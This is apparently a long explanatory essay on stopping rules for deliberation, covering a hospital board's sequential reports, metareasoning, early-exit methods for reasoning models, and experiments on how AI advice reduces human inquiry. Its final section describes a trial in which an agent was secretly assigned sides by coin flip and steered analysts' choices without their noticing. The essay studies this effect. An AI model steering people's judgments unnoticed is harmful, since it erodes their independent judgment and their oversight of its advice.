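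With constant boundaries, the board is right 94% of the time whether it stops after two reports or twelve. With shrinking boundaries, slow decisions are less accurate on average, because they tend to be those where the evidence stayed unclear. Many laboratory experiments find this pattern, and Fudenberg and colleagues' approximate boundary describes more of their subjects than a constant one does. Unclear evidence probably isn't the whole explanation. *Speed, Accuracy and Caution* notes that quick decisions are often more accurate even when people know the quality of both options, and shows that risk aversion could also lead people to require less evidence over time. Either way, a long deliberation is poor evidence that the board decided well.

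A deadline narrows the boundaries because, at a lead of +1, another report is useful only if the board can follow it with more. With two reports left before the deadline, asking again is worth 72.0, compared with 71.4 for adopting. With one left, asking again is worth 67.4, so the board should adopt.

Most of the loss comes from very tight deadlines. A board that can get at most one report gets a net value of 36. A limit of two reports raises this to 37.4, three to 40.3 and five to 41.7, compared with 42.35 with no limit. So when someone imposes a deadline, the board should work out how many reports it has time for, because a deadline that allows five hardly matters.

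### Indecision and haste from the same cause

All of this assumes that the board can put a single probability on the protocol. Some boards will commit only to a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case within it. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) shows that such a decision maker can inquire for too long and also stop too soon.

Suppose the board's range for the probability that the protocol works is 0.3 to 0.9, and it assigns a loss of 100 to either rejecting a working protocol or adopting a harmful one. It asks the AI to look for one decisive trial, which exists only if the protocol works. If the trial exists, each round of searching has an even chance of finding it. After three unsuccessful rounds, Bayes' rule lowers the range to between 0.05 and 0.53. A board that had started at 0.3 alone would now stop, since another search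 would reduce its expected loss by only 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5. But a board using the full range keeps searching, because when it is about to decline the protocol, the worst case is that the protocol works, and it therefore acts on the upper probability of 0.53.

At first, the board worries more that the protocol is harmful and that the search will be wasted. If it also foresees that it won't be able to stop later, it may quit early to avoid being drawn in. Auster and colleagues give the example of a theorist who drops a theorem after a few failed attempts, knowing how such obsessions have ended before. In their model, the early stop comes at a random moment because randomizing protects against both worst cases. A decision maker who can't foresee their own later behaviour errs only by searching for too long.

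Widening the range allows both earlier and later stops. This fits a 2016 survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox, which found that indecisive people also tend to be impulsive. However, anxiety about choosing could produce the same correlation.

The result depends on the payoffs. If declining is worth 0 whether or not the protocol works, as in the board's original problem, harm is always the worst case, so the board behaves as if its prior were 0.3.

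It also depends on the conflict between the board's present and later preferences. Epstein and Ji remove that conflict in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017). In their model, the decision maker samples more as ambiguity increases, but chooses not to learn at all once ambiguity passes a cutoff. So even without the conflict, vagueness about the starting probability can lead to either prolonged inquiry or none. A board that can name a rough starting probability avoids this problem.

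### Five answers and one mistake

Every boundary so far depends on the assumption that errors in the reports are independent. If the board asks one AI the same question several times, the AI may make the same mistake each time, perhaps because it misread one trial.

In the extreme case, every later answer repeats a favourable first answer, so the board has only one report and the chance of harm stays at 1 in 7. A board that treats the answers as independent would put the chance at 1 in 25 after two answers, 1 in 97 after three, 1 in 385 after four and 1 in 1,537 after five.

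The board expects its rule of stopping at a lead of two to err 5.9% of the time and be worth 42.35. In fact, the board always stops after the second answer and errs 20% of the time, so the rule has a gross value of 40 and a net value of 32.

This is only 4 less than the 36 it would have got by asking once, since it makes the same decision and has merely paid for a useless second answer. At the original stakes, false confidence is cheap. It becomes expensive when the stakes call for more certainty than one report can give. If harm would cost 1,000, the board waits for a lead of four, which it reaches whenever the first answer is favourable:

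- Adopting on a favourable first answer has a gross value of 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = −32.
- The reports cost 0.56 × 16 + 0.44 × 8 ≈ 12.5, because the board stops after two answers if the first is unfavourable.
- The net value is about −44.5, when the board expected 35.0.

A board that declined without asking anything would have got 0.

Partial repetition causes a smaller error. Suppose the second answer copies the first half the time and is otherwise independent. Two favourable answers then give a probability of 0.90. This is roughly halfway between 0.857 and 0.96, but the second answer has multiplied the odds by only 1.5 instead of 4. An unfavourable second answer would still divide the odds by 4, since it can't be a copy. The board should therefore give more weight to a contradiction than to an agreement when it asks the same AI again.

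Too much agreement is a warning that the reports may not be independent. Ten independent reports, each right 80% of the time, would all agree only about 11% of the time. If the board initially thought copying and independence were equally likely, ten identical answers should make it about 90% sure that the AI is copying.

People don't seem to make this adjustment naturally. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2017), which found that people systematically neglect correlation when they combine information from several sources, and earlier work by Eyster and Weizsäcker (2010) showing the same mistake in financial decisions. They also cite a theoretical result that a persuader can fully exploit this mistake to manipulate beliefs. Levy and Razin (2015) argue that the mistake can improve elections, because voters who overrate their evidence rely less on their prior preferences.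 A board that tends to ignore evidence might gain in the same way, but one that waits for a lead of four is relying on the pieces of evidence it counts being independent.

So the board should count independent sources rather than answers. If it can buy independent reports at 4 each, instead of only copies of the first, it gains 42.35 − 36 = 6.35 at the original stakes. If the loss from harm is 1,000, the gain rises to 35.0, because a single report could never justify adopting the protocol.

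## How a reasoner limits its own thinking, and how language models do it

The board's best rule, to stop when either side leads by two, took some algebra to find. It beats the simpler one-step rule by only 1.6, so a board that spent a week on the algebra would have lost more than it gained. Calculation also delays the decision, so a reasoner needs some way to limit it.

### Deciding how long to decide

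In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected-utility theory assumes that people act on everything their knowledge implies, so someone offered this bet should work out the digit, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without paradox. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains why that is hard. A person should choose the best way of deciding, given the effort each way takes. But making that choice also takes thought, so the person must first choose how to make it, and so on without end.

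The economist Herbert Simon proposed an alternative to optimizing called satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. In an example from *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a traveller wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. The traveller looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that qualifies. This saves effort, but the traveller may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for $149.

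The philosopher Jon Elster thought that satisficing also ends the regress, because at some level people can stop deliberating and do something good enough. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that choosing the standard for "good enough" itself takes deliberation. The board's case supports this objection. If the board asks for reports until it is 90% sure either way, it happens to follow the best rule, worth 42.35. If it insists on 99%, it needs a lead of four and gets only 33.2, less than it would get by buying one report and following it.

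Lipman's solution is more formal. Suppose you can take either $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. You can see the number but can't tell whether it is prime, so Lipman treats both answers as possible from your point of view, even though one is logically impossible. You could test the number, or buy a book of algorithms to help you choose a test, but you may be unsure how well either would work. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which brings new options for resolving it. Lipman proves that if we keep adding options this way for long enough (longer than an ordinary infinite sequence), we reach a point where no new ones appear, provided that no single computation can draw on too many kinds of uncertainty at once. You then pick whichever option looks best.

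This proves that a theory can account for the time and effort that thinking takes without contradicting itself. It is not much help to a board, because the theorist carries out the infinite construction and the person deciding may be badly wrong about which option is best.

Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, were less optimistic than Lipman, who acknowledges that their conclusions are quite different from his. Mongin (2000), in *Does optimization imply rationality?*, used a simpler version of their framework to argue that optimizing does not guarantee rationality. According to *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Mongin found that the regress has a solution only if the person's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the world is like. A board would meet this condition if it adopted the protocol regardless of what the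 reports contained.

A more practical answer is to adopt a fixed rule and judge it by its results over many decisions. Each refinement of the board's rule gains less than the one before. Buying one report instead of none adds 16, moving to the one-step rule adds 4.8, and moving to the best rule adds 1.6. If finding the best rule takes analyst time that costs 20, it isn't worth paying for a single decision, but it is for a hospital that expects to make thirteen similar ones. The board can't know these gains exactly without doing the work, but it can often guess that little is left to gain.

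*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* argues that we should then judge the rule and the act separately. A board using the one-step rule stops at a probability of 0.857, when asking again would be worth slightly more than stopping. It stops too early, even though it was right to use the rule. Simon would have called the stop rational because it came from appropriate deliberation. Judging the two separately seems better, since otherwise a sensible rule would excuse every mistake it produced.

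### Paying for a thought

Computer scientists treat each step of thinking as something a reasoner can buy, an approach known as metareasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to work in 1968 by Matheson and by I. J. Good, who wanted to control how a chess program searches. Eric Horvitz and others explored it in the 1980s. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then formulated it as a sequential decision problem and applied it to the game of Othello. A computation is worth making if

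(expected value of the best choice after it) − (expected value of the best choice now) > cost of the delay

This is how the board values a report, except that a computation works out what the existing facts imply instead of adding new ones. In Lipman's example, about one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime. If someone picked the number at random, you should take the gamble. A perfect test would save you $100 about once in 1,150 times, so it is worth about nine cents. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes programs that follow this rule by repeatedly running the most valuable computation available until none is worth the time or energy it takes.

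Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy makes, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the board, that limit is 40/4 = 10 reports, and the best policy uses 2.94 on average. A single run has no such limit. In about one run in 300, the board's reports are still tied after ten. The board has then spent 40, the full value of perfect information at the start, and should still ask for an eleventh report.

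Finding the best policy is usually too hard, so programs often use the one-step rule. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this rule favours another computation, so does the best policy, but that the rule can stop too soon, because it often takes more than one computation to change which choice looks best. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the last. That condition fails at 0.857, where the next report alone is worth nothing but the next two together are worth something.

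Hay and colleagues also give a check on the decision to stop. Stopping is right if a reasoner following the one-step rule would stop now and at every point it could still reach. Stopping at 0.857 fails this check, because an unfavourable report would take the board back to 0.6, where it would ask again under the one-step rule.

### How a reasoning model stops

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, then a special token that marks the end of its thinking, and then its answer. So the chain ends when the model picks that token or reaches a limit someone has set.

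The model's training has determined how likely the end-of-thinking token is at each point, and the model doesn't explicitly weigh whether another sentence is worth generating. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have treated longer responses as a sign that training is going well. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) found that the end-of-thinking token was often among the ten most likely tokens after a sentence, but that words such as "wait" and "but" tended to be even more likely.

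Researchers call it overthinking when a model stops too late and underthinking when it stops too early. "Overthinking" covers two different problems, since a model that has reached the right answer may waste time repeating it or may abandon it. *DyCon* (2026) found that the right answer first appears at a median of 33% of the way through the reasoning chain for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. These figures alone don't show how much harm the rest of the chain does, or how anyone could know that the right answer had appeared.

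### Ways to cut a chain short

Early-exit methods watch for a signal that the model has thought enough, and then insert the end-of-thinking token.

The simplest signal to stop is a repeated answer. Liu and Wang interrupt the model after each sentence, make it answer, and stop it once it has given the same answer a set number of times in a row. Other methods use the model's confidence. DEER stops when the model assigns a high enough probability to the words of its trial answer. Wang and colleagues measure how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the first token after the end of thinking, and stop when this measure stabilizes.

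*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) stops the chain at the end of a sentence if the end-of-thinking token is nearly as likely as the most likely alternative. Liu and Wang also trained a small network to predict when to stop from the model's internal activity. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals in a method called PUMA. A second model detects when a step only repeats the previous one, and PUMA then checks whether the trial answer is stable and has high confidence.

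Liu and Wang ran the QwQ-32B tests in the table, Min and colleagues ran the Qwen3-30B tests, and Song and colleagues ran the others. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and the averages cover five or six tests, mainly in mathematics and science.

| Signal for stopping | Model and test | Accuracy without and with the exit | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answer | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 98% → 59% | 77% |
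| Repeated answer | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, average | 81.7% → 23.2% | 91% |
| Confidence (DEER) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, average | 81.7% → 81.3% | 22% |
| End-of-thinking token | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, average | 83.7% → 79.7% | 27% |
| End-of-thinking token | Qwen3-32B, average | 82.4% → 82.6% | 8% |
| Learned exit | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 98% → 93% | 32% |
| Repetition and confidence (PUMA) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, average | 81.7% → 82.5% | 28% |

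On hard problems, repeated answers are a poor signal that a model can stop reasoning. If you interrupt it early in a proof and ask for an answer, it may give the same bad guess several times in a row before it has done the useful work. Stopping when answers repeat works better on questions that need little reasoning. On a set of factual questions, it cut QwQ-32B's token use by 45% and slightly raised its accuracy.

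The other methods save some computation but probably don't improve answers. PUMA's accuracy gain of 0.8 points depends on one set of 30 competition problems, and without that set its accuracy would have fallen. Wang and colleagues report savings of 12–22% on two mathematics tests without loss of accuracy. Checking for the right moment to stop can also use more computation than it saves. On a set of science questions, DEER made one 8-billion-parameter model produce about four times as many tokens as it would have otherwise, because DEER repeatedly prompted it for trial answers.

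If the board buys a single report and follows it, each percentage point of the report's accuracy is worth 1. A round costs 4 in total, and most of that probably goes on meetings and waiting for a decision, so cutting the AI's thinking time by a quarter would rarely be worth losing even one point. A company that answers millions of questions a day may reasonably give up some accuracy to save thinking time, and the board should find out whether its AI provider has done so.

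### The best stop in hindsight

Song and colleagues also measured how much a model could gain by stopping its reasoning at the best point. They cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's chains of thought at every sentence, made the model answer each time, and picked the best stopping point afterwards. On mathematics and tool-use tests, this improved average accuracy by 8% and used 72% fewer thinking tokens. Their practical method did much worse with the same model. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 62.8%.

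Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 963 questions. They generated 16 chains of reasoning for each model and question, and sampled 16 answers at each possible stopping point. On average, the models produced 64.3% of their thinking tokens after accuracy first peaked, and their final accuracy was 9.03 points below that peak.

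Guan and colleagues then calculated the best accuracy that three kinds of stopping rule could reach for a given average number of tokens, if all the results were known in advance. Always thinking to the end gave 72.3%. Choosing for each question whether to think fully or not at all could reach about 73%, and setting a separate limit for each question could reach about 76%. Choosing a separate stopping point for each chain could reach about 81%, or match the 72.3% with only 14% of the tokens. They tested one published method of each kind, including ThinkBrake, and all three fell short of these ideals.

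Part of that gap isn't real, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. If a model guesses at random on a four-option question at ten stages, it will be right at least once 94% of the time, so choosing the best stage in hindsight would appear to raise its accuracy from 25% to 94%. Guan and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling 16 answers at each stage, but they don't eliminate it. The apparent loss from overthinking was 11.07 points when they used four of those answers and 9.03 when they used all 16, and it was still falling as the number approached 16.

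*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) avoids most of this problem by restarting chains from the same point. It compares the probability that the model is right if it stops now with the probability that it will be right if it continues. Both are needed to decide whether to stop. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer if the model continues. If stopping now would give the right answer 75% of the time in the first chain but only 25% of the time in the second, the model should stop the first and continue the second.

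Researchers took 379 moments when a 1.5-billion-parameter model first held a correct answer, and continued its reasoning from each one four times. The model kept its answer in all four continuations for 348 of them, and continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Even a stopping rule with access to the right answers would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for one with 7 billion parameters. None of the 44 usable stopping rules they tried on the smaller model both improved accuracy and saved tokens.

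Zhou and colleagues also explain why long chains look so inaccurate. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points, even though the chains that kept going became 20 points more accurate. The average fell because the chains for easy problems had finished, leaving those for hard ones. Slow human decisions are less accurate on average partly for the same reason.

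These two studies conflict less than they seem to. On MATH-500, Guan and colleagues also found a loss of only 1.8 points. Their large average loss comes mostly from multiple-choice science questions (17.0 points) and programming problems (12.4 points). Lucky guesses probably inflate the science figure, but they explain the programming figure less easily, because a blind guess won't pass a programming test. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, so overthinking may still do real harm in other subjects.

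### Easy questions, hard questions and larger models

A model could avoid overthinking by hardly thinking at all, so a fair test has to penalize thinking too little as well as too much. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre rod, and hard ones, such as logic puzzles and competition mathematics. On the easy questions, a right answer earned less credit the more tokens the model used to think, and none after 1,000. On the hard ones, only accuracy counted. The overall score is an average of the two scores that stays close to the lower one.

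OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 71.1, with 78.6 on the easy questions and 65.0 on the hard ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't produce a separate chain of thought, scored 95.3 on the easy questions but 9.8 on the hard ones, for an overall score of 17.8. Qwen3-235B-A22B in its thinking mode had the opposite weakness. It answered 98.3% of the easy questions correctly but used an average of 1,632 tokens, which reduced its score on them to 14.6. Aggarwal and colleagues tried several remedies, which often improved one score but lowered the other.

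The limit of 1,000 tokens is arbitrary, and someone who wants one correct answer may not care whether it took 200 tokens or 1,600. For a consequential decision, underthinking seems a much more serious error than overthinking, because a wrong report can do the board considerable harm, while a few extra seconds hardly matter.

Even the newest closed models in this test date from 2025 and have since been replaced. The later experiments by Min, Guan, Zhou and their colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Most exit methods require access to the model's probabilities or control over its chain of thought, which outsiders seldom have with closed models. Wang and colleagues partly got around this by using a small local model to monitor Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and determine when to stop it.

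Within a family of models, larger ones seem to lose less from thinking too long. In Guan and colleagues' results, the loss from thinking past the peak fell from 13.4 points in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 8.9 in the 32-billion version, and from 9.1 in the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 5.6 in the larger. The share of thinking after the peak didn't fall in either family. If the pattern continues, the best current models may waste many tokens but seldom lose a right answer by thinking too long.

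### What a settled answer shows

If the AI has given the board the same answer at each of the last ten steps of its chain, that is evidence that more thinking of the same kind won't change the answer, but much weaker evidence that the answer is right. The models Guan and colleagues tested got 37% of the science questions wrong even when they were allowed to finish thinking.

A learned exit doesn't necessarily fix this. Liu and Wang trained theirs to recognize the point from which the model's answer would match its own final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This makes training easier, since nobody has to supply the right answers, but the exit learns to detect when the model's answer has stopped changing.

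Stopping when an answer seems settled can make a model keep an error it would have corrected. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measured how often models that reason about images and text reached a correct answer and then lost it. Stopping the models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps halved the length of their reasoning but raised the rate of such losses from 10.1% to 18.4%. Presumably some models had left the right answer, settled briefly on a wrong one, and would have recovered if they had continued.

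Zhou and colleagues measured how large that recovery can be. They took 90 chains that had reached a correct answer and inserted a sentence into each, claiming that the answer was a mistake and that a different, wrong answer was correct. The model was right only 32% of the time when made to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue. A board member who objects to the AI's conclusion and accepts its first reply may therefore get a worse answer than one who lets it work through the objection, though this evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a small model doing mathematics.

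Neither the board nor the AI can use the best stop in hindsight, because finding it requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a stopping rule as the first section defines one. It helps estimate how much better a rule could do, but a developer who advertises that estimate as an expected gain is promising an improvement that no usable method has delivered.

The AI's thinking and the board's inquiry can also need to stop at different times. Suppose the board has had one favourable report and the AI has settled on its answer. More thinking by the AI is worth almost nothing, so it should stop, but asking an independent source for a report would still make a small expected profit. ("Rules for an AI that must ask, act, abstain or hand over" covers whether the AI should then ask the board a question or act by itself.) The board should look for that source before it adopts the protocol, however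 sure the AI has become.

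## How AI advice changes when people stop looking

Whether a board looks for an independent source depends partly on what the AI has already told it. Advice received before that search changes how much the board has left to learn, and therefore how much further inquiry is worth. As noted in the first section, Chen and colleagues found that this can lower gross value even when people weigh accurate advice perfectly.

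### A clinician who reads the AI first

In the main example, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill, or contraindicated, meaning the treatment would harm them. Not treating is worth 0 in all three cases.

| Condition | Probability | Payoff from treating | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | +1 | 44.5% | 0% |
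| Contraindicated | 0.6 | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 0.1 | +3 | 85.6% | 100% |

If she knew nothing more, treating would be worth 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2, so she would treat nobody. But she can run tests, and a test costs more the more it reduces her uncertainty. (The model measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when every possibility is equally likely.) Complete certainty would cost about 0.90 and add only 0.60, so she buys a partial test for 0.244. The gross value of her decisions is then

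0.3 × 0.445 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.0145 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.856 × 3 ≈ 0.364

and the net value is 0.120.

Now an AI tells her, for free and without error, whether the patient is severely ill. One time in ten it flags a severe case, and she treats the patient for a payoff of 3. Otherwise the patient has a one-third chance of being low risk and a two-thirds chance of being contraindicated. Finding out which would gain her 0.33 but lose her 0.64, and no partial test would gain more than it lost. So she neither tests nor treats these patients. Gross and net value are both 0.300.

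Net value has risen by 0.180, but gross value has fallen by 0.064, or 17.6%. Severe patients gain 0.043 because she no longer misses any, and contraindicated patients gain 0.026 because she no longer treats any. But the low-risk patients she used to find and treat lose 0.133. Testing had been worth the money because one test could find two kinds of patient who needed treatment. Once the AI had found the more valuable kind, testing for the other kind alone was no longer worth the money.

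### Why two states are safer than three

Chen and colleagues' proof that this can't happen with two states assumes that the effort of inquiry equals the drop in some measure of uncertainty, and that people can run any test they like, however fine. Someone who is unsure between two states then inquires until the probability they assign to one of them reaches either of two stopping points, which don't depend on where between them the person started. Advice that leaves the person between these points reduces how much they inquire but doesn't change where they stop, so the average quality of the decision stays the same. Advice that carries the person past a stopping point leaves them surer than they would have chosen to become through their own inquiry, which can only help.

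With three states, beliefs no longer lie on a single line, and advice can move a person to a belief with different stopping points. The clinician had only one question left, whether the case was low risk or contraindicated, and the best choice at that point was to stop at once.

The hospital board has only two states but isn't fully protected, because it can't buy any test it likes. It can buy only whole reports that are right 80% of the time. Suppose the AI gives the board one free opinion, after which the board can buy independent reports at 4 each and stops when it should:

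| Accuracy of the free opinion | Reports bought afterwards | Chance of adopting a harmful protocol | Gross value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 2.94 | 5.9% | 54.1 | 42.4 |
| 80% | 1.94 | 5.9% | 54.1 | 46.4 |
| 86% (six in seven) | 0.83 | 15.3% | 51.8 | 48.4 |
| 95% | 0 | 5% | 55 | 55 |
| 99% | 0 | 1% | 59 | 59 |

An opinion that is right 80% of the time replaces the first report and saves the board 4. An opinion that is right six times in seven increases the board's net value, but also makes it more than twice as likely to adopt a harmful protocol. If that opinion is favourable, the probability that the protocol helps rises to 0.9. Another report is then not quite worth its cost, so the board adopts the protocol at once. Without the opinion, it would have continued until the probability reached 0.96.

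Even a careful board can lose gross value if it can only buy whole reports. The claim in the first section that any loss of gross value must come from error or somebody's incentives is right for a board that can buy information in any quantity.

The table also shows that improving advice can hurt before it helps. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some piece of advice lowers gross value, there is a way to improve an AI steadily, from telling people nothing to telling them everything, that makes gross value fall before it rises. In the clinician's case, suppose the AI first checks a growing share of patients for severe illness, then gives a growing share a complete diagnosis instead. Gross value falls from 0.364 to 0.300 in the first stage. It rises towards 0.600 in the second, but doesn't return to 0.364 until about 21% of patients receive a complete diagnosis. A hospital that upgraded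 its AI during the first stage would see accuracy scores improve while its treatment decisions got worse.

Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. A clinician ignores the AI and tests as before if interpreting its output takes more effort than running the tests. When the output takes no effort to interpret, she reads it and may stop testing.

### Whose loss is it?

The clinician's gain of 0.180 is the 0.244 she saves on tests minus the 0.064 she loses in treatment quality. Net value is the right measure of when to stop if the people who bear the burden of the inquiry also live with the decision, which may not be the case here. If the tests take up the clinician's own time, she benefits from the saving while the low-risk patients bear the loss in treatment quality.

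Whether patients gain overall depends on who benefits from the saving. If the tests are painful or the patients pay for them, much of the 0.244 goes to the patients, and the AI may have left them better off as a group, though not those who missed a useful treatment. If the clinician spends the freed hours on other patients, patients get some of the saving back that way. If she goes home earlier, her patients are worse off. Similarly, with the opinion that is right six times in seven, the board saves about 8.4 in reports, but the expected outcome for patients is 2.35 worse.

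None of this calls for a more careful clinician, since she has made no error that care would correct. But she does respond to prices. If the hospital cut the cost of testing by about 7% for patients the AI had called non-severe, some testing would become worthwhile again, and a cut of about a fifth would bring gross value back to 0.364. ("Who ends the deliberation, and rules fixed in advance" covers interfaces that slow people down instead.)

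I would not lean too hard on the exact figures.

These results depend on measuring the cost of tests by entropy. Accurate advice always raises net value under that measure, but Chen and colleagues give an example with a different measure in which accurate advice lowers both gross and net value.

### Six questions about films

Real people may stop looking because there is an answer on the screen, whereas the clinician stops because she has correctly worked out that more tests aren't worth it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026).

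Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's *Momo*. They could decline any question by writing "I don't know" or leaving it blank. Some could also consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The experimenters had picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the AI almost always got them wrong.

In Study 1a, participants queried the AI live. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so from Study 1b onwards the experimenters showed answers recorded earlier. In Studies 2 to 4, they also paid half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, they repeated this rule at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

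Each cell below gives the figure without the AI and then with it:

| Study | People | Paid for accuracy | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | no | 36% → 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | no | 44% → 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| 2 | | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| 3 | 843 | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | – |
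| 3 | | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | – |
| 4 | 853 | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | – |
| 4 | | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | – |

With the AI, people almost stopped declining to answer. If they had used it only on questions they would otherwise have left blank, the share of correct answers would have stayed about the same. But among unpaid participants it fell by roughly two thirds, so some of them must have accepted the AI's wrong answers in place of right ones they already had or could have reached.

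Fewer people declined to answer in Study 2 even without the AI, perhaps because asking them how confident they were encouraged them to guess. Only Study 2 measured confidence, so the evidence for the rise in confidence from about 30 to 76 comes from a single experiment.

Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In Study 4, where they couldn't avoid the advice, they declined about as rarely as in Study 3. This matters for a board whose software puts an AI summary at the top of every document, because its members may never decide to consult the AI.

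Payment helped somewhat, raising the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each study when the AI was available. People also asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. But they still followed the advice far too often. Under the payment rule, the average person in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and 36 cents with it, compared with a basic fee of 30 pence for taking part.

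### A prediction that failed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that payment would make people decline more often and that the AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, payment raised the share of declined answers by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it. They conclude that payment and AI access work largely independently.

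That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Payment raised the figure from 2% to 8% with the AI, a fourfold increase, and from 32% to 41% without it, an increase of little more than a quarter. In relative terms, payment had a larger effect when the AI was there, which is the opposite of the prediction. Because one group started so close to zero, we can't really tell from the data whether the two effects are independent, but small payments did leave most of the AI's effect in place. Nobody has tried the experiment with large stakes or with participants who have a reputation to lose.

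### What wrong-by-design advice can show

People usually have good reason to follow an accurate AI, so it is hard to distinguish sensible delegation from laziness in an experiment with accurate advice. Experiments with wrong advice partly avoid this problem. They show that people will replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer, and that they can become more confident while becoming less accurate.

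Participants could reasonably have trusted the AI, because nobody had told them that it was nearly always wrong. Under the payment rule, a person should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who believed that the AI was right about films three times in four should have followed it and reported a confidence of about 75, which is roughly what people did report. That belief was not far-fetched. When the experimenters put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. If the advice had come from one of those models, the same willingness to answer could have raised accuracy.

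But trust in the AI can't be the whole explanation, because payment changed how people behaved without changing the AI. Participants who were paid for right answers asked for advice less and overrode it more, even though advice that takes a few seconds should be more attractive when a right answer earns money. Some participants apparently had doubts that they didn't bother to act on when nothing was at stake. The basic fee was small, and copying an answer off the screen is about as easy as typing "I don't know".

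Declining to answer is also different from continuing to look. Participants could have searched the web or asked another model, and the experimenters didn't record whether they did. So the experiments show that AI advice makes people quicker to commit to an answer, but not how much inquiry it replaces. The obvious next step is to test whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right, or when they know how often it is right.

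### Fifty analysts and a coin

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a task closer to a consequential decision than film trivia in a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They had 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out what caused what from data) evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code.

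In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four choices on which competent people could differ: the measure of success, the method of comparison, which farms to include, and how to weight them. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, but the analysts didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly for its side and to change its mind if the data were clearly against it.

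The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Analysts who made up their own minds at the final step had therefore often relied on analytical choices that the earlier flips had decided.

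The trial did not directly measure how far the analysts inquired. Its four registered measures cover what they chose, what they recommended, and whether they switched sides. The closest figure is in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account of the trial on the German trade site KIberblick. In 39% of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its view before the analysts took a position, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

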